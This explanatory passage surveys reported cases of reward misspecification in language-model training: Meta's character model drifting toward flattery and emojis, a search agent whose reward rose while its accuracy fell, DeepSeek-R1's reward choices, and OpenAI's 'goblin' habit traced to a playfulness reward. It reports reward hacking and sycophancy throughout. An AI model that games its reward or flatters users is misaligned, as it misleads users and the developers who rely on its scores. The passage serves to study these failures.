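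*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of another Meta model, which plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward comes from a preference reward model. On real users' conversations, this reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a week-long A/B test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also spiked. On internal conversations, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats a gap like this between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for win rates of about 60% and no more than 65%.

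Nie and colleagues also looked at thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, and often gave one at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored long answers above questions, and flattery above substance. After version 12, the team used the ratings only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their measure of success has a similar weakness, though, because the sycophantic GPT-4o update also brought users back more often.

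### A search agent that looked better and answered worse

Small teams meet the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. When Verma rewarded only correctness, the agent often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma therefore added four terms:

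$$R = F_1 + \underbrace{w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}}_{A}$$

$F_1$ measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much the retrieved passages support the answer. The other terms penalize tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, its grounding was about 88%, and it searched only about once per question, but its exact-match accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The penalty for searching may have contributed, because questions that combine two facts often need two searches. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

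Verma's remedy was to make the added terms depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

Suppose one answer is wrong but well grounded and took few searches, with $F_1 = 0$ and $A = 0.25$, while another is partly right but took several searches, with $F_1 = 0.3$ and $A = -0.1$. The plain sum is higher for the wrong answer, at 0.25 versus 0.20. The gated reward is 0 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the partly right one. This gate is a smoother version of the one that stopped language models from sacrificing correctness for brevity in the controlled experiments described earlier. It also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after ten repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. If the agent is almost never right, the gate stays closed and the agent can't learn from the added terms.

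The evidence for the remedy is incomplete. A run without the gate did worse than the full design, and a run on $F_1$ alone collapsed after making too many searches, so the extra terms seem useful when gated. The runs that removed one term at a time did not finish. Verma also evaluated a later version of the agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point gap, which Verma has not explained, is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy. The fall is therefore good evidence of reward hacking only if the accuracies before and after it came from the same evaluation.

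### Costs that developers accepted

Developers sometimes knowingly accept a side effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes an earlier version that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To discourage this, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If a correct answer earns 1, writing a tenth of the words in the wrong language lowers the total reward by 0.1.

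DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the one it released. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed limited, mathematics scores hardly changed and coding scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the output easier to read. Few developers publish a comparison with and without a single reward term.

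DeepSeek also limited its preference rewards. During training on a learned helpfulness reward, the reward rose while the model's performance fell on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. The developers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For reasoning problems, *DeepSeek-R1* used only rewards that a program could check.

### Finding the reward at fault

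OpenAI traced one odd habit to a particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

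The habit also spread beyond the setting OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that imitation contributed to the spread, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

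Tracing a trait to a reward is sometimes harder than this. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. The reward model may also have favoured the cheerful tone that goes with emojis.

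The GPT-4o case shows that a change in rewards can make a product with 500 million weekly users worse even when offline tests and user trials look good. It can't show which reward was responsible, and none of these reports reveals how common such failures are. The closest figure is Meta's count of one setback in eight deployed versions of one product, judged by engagement. Failures that nobody notices go unreported. OpenAI, for example, began counting uses of "goblin" only because users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, staff then checked for verbal tics, and a researcher who had come across the word a few times asked them to include it.
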